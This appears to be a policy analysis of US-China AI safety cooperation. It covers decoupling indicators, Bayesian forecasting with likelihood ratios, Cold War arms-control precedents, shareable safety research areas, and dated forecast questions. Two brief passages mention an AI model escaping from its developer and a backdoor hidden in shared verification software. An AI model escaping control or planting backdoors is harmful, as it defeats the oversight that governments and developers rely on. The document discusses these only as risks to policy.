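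Han and colleagues found that the US and Chinese innovation systems had been integrating steadily since 2000, and VoxChina's *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports continued but asymmetric integration in AI. ASPI, the Australian think tank, found the opposite in joint papers on critical technologies, and the result was even clearer when it divided the number of joint papers by the two countries' average research output. Both results can be true, because an inventor can cite a foreign patent without anyone's permission, whereas a joint paper needs willing authors in both countries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding says in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling* that policies, papers and patents can each give a different picture.

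All these measures miss secret conduct. A classified laboratory may publish no papers or patents, and an official can quietly stop a shipment without issuing a rule that could be counted. The measures probably miss more of China's conduct, so an index that treats missing evidence as zero would make China look less competitive than the United States even if the two behaved identically.

### Checking conduct against belief

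Conduct can also mislead about what officials think. DigiChina points out that governments adopted many of their restrictions to address specific concerns, and that some decoupling was a side effect. Internal documents can help distinguish intended effects from side effects. Curi and Caputo report that in May 2026 Lutnick received a memo on Megaspeed whose preparation Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw. If so, the Commerce Department's inaction after that date was deliberate. The memo doesn't include Lutnick's reason, although the sources attribute the inaction to fear of a wider trade war.

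Surveys could measure *s* more directly by asking officials to choose between outcomes. Suppose option A brings their country 10 and the rival 5, while option B brings 12 and 14. Someone who prefers A accepts a smaller gain at home to hold the rival back, which implies *s* above 2/9, or about 0.22. A series of such questions would narrow the range. The political scientists Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim tested similar preferences among Americans in a 2017 study of trade, and some respondents preferred a policy that helped America and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both. This shows people can hold such preferences, but ordinary voters' views on trade are weak evidence of what officials think about AI. Officials might also give the answer their superiors want, especially in Beijing.

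Budgets are harder to fake, but they leave out much of the cost. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in America, while the Bureau of Industry and Security ran the country's export controls on less than $200 million a year. The bureau's budget excludes the sales that exporters lose, so spending alone is a poor guide to whether Washington cares more about building chips or about denying them to China. If the government compensated the exporters, taxpayers would bear that cost, and a decision to keep the controls would be much better evidence of rivalry.

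## Forecasting safety cooperation from these indicators

"Will America and China cooperate on AI safety?" is too vague to forecast, because the two governments could keep meeting for years without warning each other of an accident. Four outcomes need separate forecasts.

| Outcome | What would count | What it would require | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued talks | Officials hold another session on AI | A few days of their time | One confirmed session, in September |
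| Incident notification | One government warns the other about a real incident | Admitting a weakness | Channel agreed, no known use |
| Joint testing | Government bodies from both countries test the same model together | Sharing methods, and perhaps access to the model | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices |
| Verified limits on development | Both accept a limit that the other can check | Giving up some progress and letting outsiders look | No known negotiations |

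These outcomes constrain each other's probabilities. Two governments that let inspectors into their data centres to verify limits would almost certainly be talking as well, so forecasters should not rate verified limits as more likely than continued talks.

The AI dialogue also depends on the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the September session took place within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue would probably stop too, whatever either government thought about AI.

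### Likelihood ratios and double counting

A forecaster can express a starting estimate as odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one government will use the incident channel by the end of 2027, or odds of 1 to 4. The governments then extend their trade truce. If the forecaster thinks an extension has a 60 per cent chance when the channel will be used and a 40 per cent chance when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27 per cent.

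Forecasters can easily go wrong when several pieces of evidence arrive together. Wu reported that the September summit produced an extension of the truce, progress on tariff cuts, a Chinese promise to buy American coal, a plan for military crisis communications and the AI dialogue. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the forecaster treats them as independent, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The odds become 7.6 to 4, and the probability rises to about 65 per cent.

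That is far too high, because all five came from one meeting between two leaders who wanted it to go well. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the other four were, given the truce extension. Suppose each had a 90 per cent chance of following if the channel is going to be used and an 85 per cent chance if it isn't. Each then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and the final probability is 32 per cent, which means double counting had added 33 percentage points.

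The same applies to bad news. If the truce lapses on 10 January, tariffs may rise, coal orders may stop and officials may cancel the next AI session, all within a week. Together, these events would mostly be one piece of evidence about the relationship.

The ratio also depends on which outcome is being forecast. A truce extension is good evidence that talks will continue, because the talks take place within the trade consultations, but it is almost no evidence about verified limits on development, which neither government has asked for in public.

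### Do restrictions predict less cooperation?

The autumn of 2026 suggests that new restrictions are not a reliable sign that cooperation is about to suffer. China published its draft export catalogue three weeks after it agreed to the incident channel. Washington's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, the same day that Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed that day to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

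So a new restriction does not make a safety promise impossible, but the autumn is a poor test of whether it makes one less likely. Suppose that a promise follows within six weeks of a restriction 60 per cent of the time if restrictions make no difference, and 30 per cent of the time if they make promises less likely. The Shenzhen understanding came within six weeks of both restrictions. Counting it as two successes gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the probability that restrictions make no difference from 50 to 80 per cent. But there was only one understanding, so the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 67 per cent.

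Even that estimate is too high, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to meet in Shenzhen, and leaders rarely leave a summit without announcing something. If the chance of an announcement were 90 per cent with safety cooperation to come and 80 per cent without it, an announcement would raise the probability of cooperation only from 50 to 53 per cent.

A longer record helps a little.

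| Year | American chip policy | New commitments on AI by both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First controls on AI chips | None |
| 2023 | Tighter thresholds in October | Bletchley Declaration and a plan for talks in November |
| 2024 | Controls on memory in December | Geneva talks in May, statement on nuclear weapons in November |
| 2025 | H20 ban reversed, H200 sales agreed | None |
| 2026 | H200 licences from January, rule on rented chips in November | Dialogue and incident channel in September, military understanding in November |

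The two governments made several promises to each other about AI in 2023 and 2024, when Washington was tightening, but no new ones in 2025, when it did most of its loosening. The simple theory predicts the opposite, though a new president and a trade war probably explain much of what happened in 2025.

Restrictions and promises may also have increased together because AI became more capable, which gave both governments more technology to protect and more accidents to fear. This could have happened even if each restriction made cooperation slightly harder. Five years of data from one pair of countries are not enough to separate these effects.

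Restrictions could also do harm that a list of promises would miss. Officials who resent a chip rule might still attend every meeting but refuse to explain how they test models. The harm may also come later. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts say the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain the truce. The same two leaders met three times in 2026 and were keen to look friendly, and Ng describes them holding hands and hugging briefly in Shenzhen. Their successors might react very differently to the same restrictions.

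### Embargoes and agreements in the Cold War

The Cold War provides a longer record of rivals who restricted trade and still made agreements. From 1950 to 1994 America and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept shared lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. During the same period America and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear tests, naval accidents and missiles, with mixed results.

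| Attempt | What it asked for | How each side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Inspectors inside each country | The Soviet Union refused |
| Full test ban, 1958–1963 | No nuclear tests anywhere | Inspections of suspicious underground events | Talks failed over the number of inspections |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Air samples and other remote detection | Signed and mostly kept |
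| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Safer behaviour by warships and aircraft | Each navy sees the other's ships | Signed, with regular reviews |
| SALT I, 1972 | Limits on missile launchers | Satellites | Signed and mostly kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Broader limits on missiles and bombers | Mainly satellites | The US Senate never approved it |

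CoCom existed during all of these negotiations except those over the Baruch Plan, so its existence could not have helped anyone predict which year would bring a treaty. Its strictness is more informative. Members shortened their lists in the 1950s and tightened controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The agreements of 1972 came while trade was growing, and arms talks went badly in the early 1980s. This gives some support to the idea that tightening is a bad sign. But the invasion caused both the tighter controls and the failure of SALT II, because it led President Jimmy Carter to ask the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty.

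The events of 1987 don't fit the idea. That year Americans learned that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In December Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to allow inspections in both countries. A scandal over smuggled technology evidently need not prevent a safety agreement in the same year, which is relevant to the dispute over Megaspeed.

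During the Cold War, the ability to verify compliance was a better predictor of arms control agreements than trade was. The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while America wanted at least seven, so they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. Fear also helped, as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came less than a year before both the test ban and the first hotline between Washington and Moscow. A frightening AI accident could make an agreement more likely too, especially if neither government blamed the other for it.

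### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI is much harder to monitor than missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they would planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a model can do are often wrong. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. Each side would first have to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

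Private companies also matter far more than they did under the Incidents at Sea agreement, when the navies that followed it commanded their own ships. If an American company's AI model escapes, the company may know days before anyone in government does, and may want to keep quiet to protect its reputation. Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of, so domestic rules on reporting incidents could affect how well the channel works as much as relations with Beijing do.

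America and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so the embargo cost America little and Moscow had limited ability to retaliate. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths. A chip rule in 2027 could therefore damage talks more than a CoCom rule did, and the Cold War record probably understates the harm such restrictions would do now.

China's record with hotlines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Beijing had also cancelled several military dialogues the previous summer, after House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Chinese officials have withdrawn communication when they are angry, which is when an incident channel is most useful.

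### Which safety work rivals can share

Some kinds of safety work are easier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers how serious four dangers are in four areas of safety work. Joint work might make AI more powerful in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

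| Area | Example | A main danger | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A country steers the rules to suit its own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | The rival uses them to build harmful systems | Higher |
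| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets or improve the rival's models | Higher |

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification mostly confirms claims a country has already made, so it need not reveal anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who discover flaws, to make backdoors easier to find.

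Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. When researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, they had a better way to both test and use models. Realistic tests of hacking ability may also require details of a country's own networks. Tests for false or biased content are much easier to share.

The model of rivalry gives the same ranking. Suppose a shared definition of an incident brings each country a benefit of 1. The definition is worth 1 − *s* to America, which is positive whenever the rivalry weight *s* is below 1. A joint test of hacking ability might bring each country a safety benefit of 3 but also teach China techniques worth another 2. The test is worth 3 − 5*s* to America, so America would agree to it only if *s* were below 0.6. A government with *s* = 0.8 would accept the definition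 and refuse the test, although the test would do more for safety.

These judgements are qualitative, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each area. They also assessed research on verification, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting verified limits. Methods for checking how a country uses its chips are still at an early stage, and a government could help develop them without intending to let anyone use them on its own laboratories.

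Their categories are still useful for forecasting. A common definition of an AI incident is among the easier things to agree on, so continued failure to produce one would be a bad sign. The exchange Bessent expects on "evaluating and testing advanced models", as quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, falls partly in the harder category. If it happens at all, it will probably begin with general procedures.

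### Is joint research on AI governance growing?

Researchers outside government already do some of this work together. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, argues that such cooperation "intensified" under Trump while official cooperation broke down. Li gives several examples:

- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of a dialogue that began in October 2019, and have published a joint glossary of AI terms.
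- The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists, have met five times since October 2023.
- Eighty-eight people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for safety research.

This is good evidence that cooperation survived, but it doesn't show that cooperation grew. Li lists meetings and documents without comparing their numbers across periods. The sources cited for the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds date from 2024, before Trump returned to office, although the glossary's update in January 2026 shows that the project was still active. The Singapore total includes signatories from nine countries besides America and China, and doesn't show how many came from either of those two.

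Counts of papers can't settle the question either. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign source of coauthors for American AI safety researchers, and kept that position. But most American safety papers had no foreign coauthors. The study also leaves out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so its series ends before the period Li describes.

Li argues convincingly that these dialogues have survived because private foundations pay for much of the work and the participants don't need a diplomatic agreement. But if the dialogues would continue under friendly and hostile governments alike, their survival has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is weak evidence of what governments will do. They may still have practical value, since officials who want to define an incident could borrow from the glossary.

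### How earlier predictions turned out

Before the September talks, Li observed that no bilateral framework for AI cooperation had followed the trade truce of October 2025, and thought that none might appear during Trump's presidency. One appeared within months. Li had taken Washington's hostility to global AI governance as a sign of its attitude to a deal with Beijing, but the administration wanted a deal despite that hostility.

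Other expectations were also wrong. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the governments planned further talks after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The next session took place 28 months after Geneva, under a different US president. Paul Triolo expected the September talks to produce basic definitions at most. Instead, the governments announced an incident channel without publishing a definition of an incident.

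None of these writers gave a probability, so nobody can score them properly. The usual method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who had given the channel a 10 per cent chance would have scored (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and someone who had said 40 per cent would have scored 0.36. But the first person would have scored better if the summit had failed, so it takes dozens of forecasts, not one, to tell skill from luck.

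Expert forecasts of safety cooperation do not deserve automatic trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolations of recent trends usually did better. Extrapolating from recent American-Chinese talks on AI would give a forecast of occasional meetings, vague promises and long gaps.

### Six questions with dates

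Good forecasting questions need a deadline and a way to settle disputes. "Will the AI dialogue meet in November 2026?" is ambiguous because the two governments worded that deadline differently and might count the Shenzhen summit as a session. The questions below require public confirmation and exclude summits. The estimates are rough judgements.

| Question | Deadline | What counts as yes | Estimate |
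|---|---|---|---|
| Will officials hold another session of the AI dialogue? | 30 June 2027 | Both governments confirm a session held after 5 December 2026; leaders' meetings do not count | 70% |
| Will the governments agree on what an AI incident is? | 31 December 2027 | Both publish definitions with the same substance | 15% |
| Will there be a documented use of the incident channel? | 31 December 2027 | A named official of either government confirms a warning about a real incident; test messages do not count | 20% |
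| Will the two countries carry out a joint evaluation? | 31 December 2027 | Government bodies from both publish results of a test that they ran together on the same model | 7% |
| Will they accept a verified limit on AI development? | 31 December 2028 | Both adopt a limit on training or releasing models, and the other side or a third party can check it | 2% |
| Will talks survive the next restriction? | 31 December 2027 | Officials hold a dialogue session within 120 days of the first new American or Chinese export control on AI chips or models in 2027; void if there is none by 31 August | 45% |

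The 20 per cent estimate for documented use is the product of two guesses, a 50 per cent chance that either government sends a warning and a 40 per cent chance that the public then hears about it from a named official. Because the governments may use the channel without the public hearing about it this way, a "no" resolution would not prove that the channel failed.

The question about restrictions needs a comparison. If sessions occurred at a steady rate, a 70 per cent chance of one by the end of June would mean a chance of about 50 per cent in any 120-day period. An estimate of 45 per cent after a new restriction therefore implies that restrictions only slightly reduce the chance of a session. One result in 2026 won't show whether that is right. Forecasters could ask the same question after every new control, along with one about a similar period without a new control, and compare the results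 after several years.
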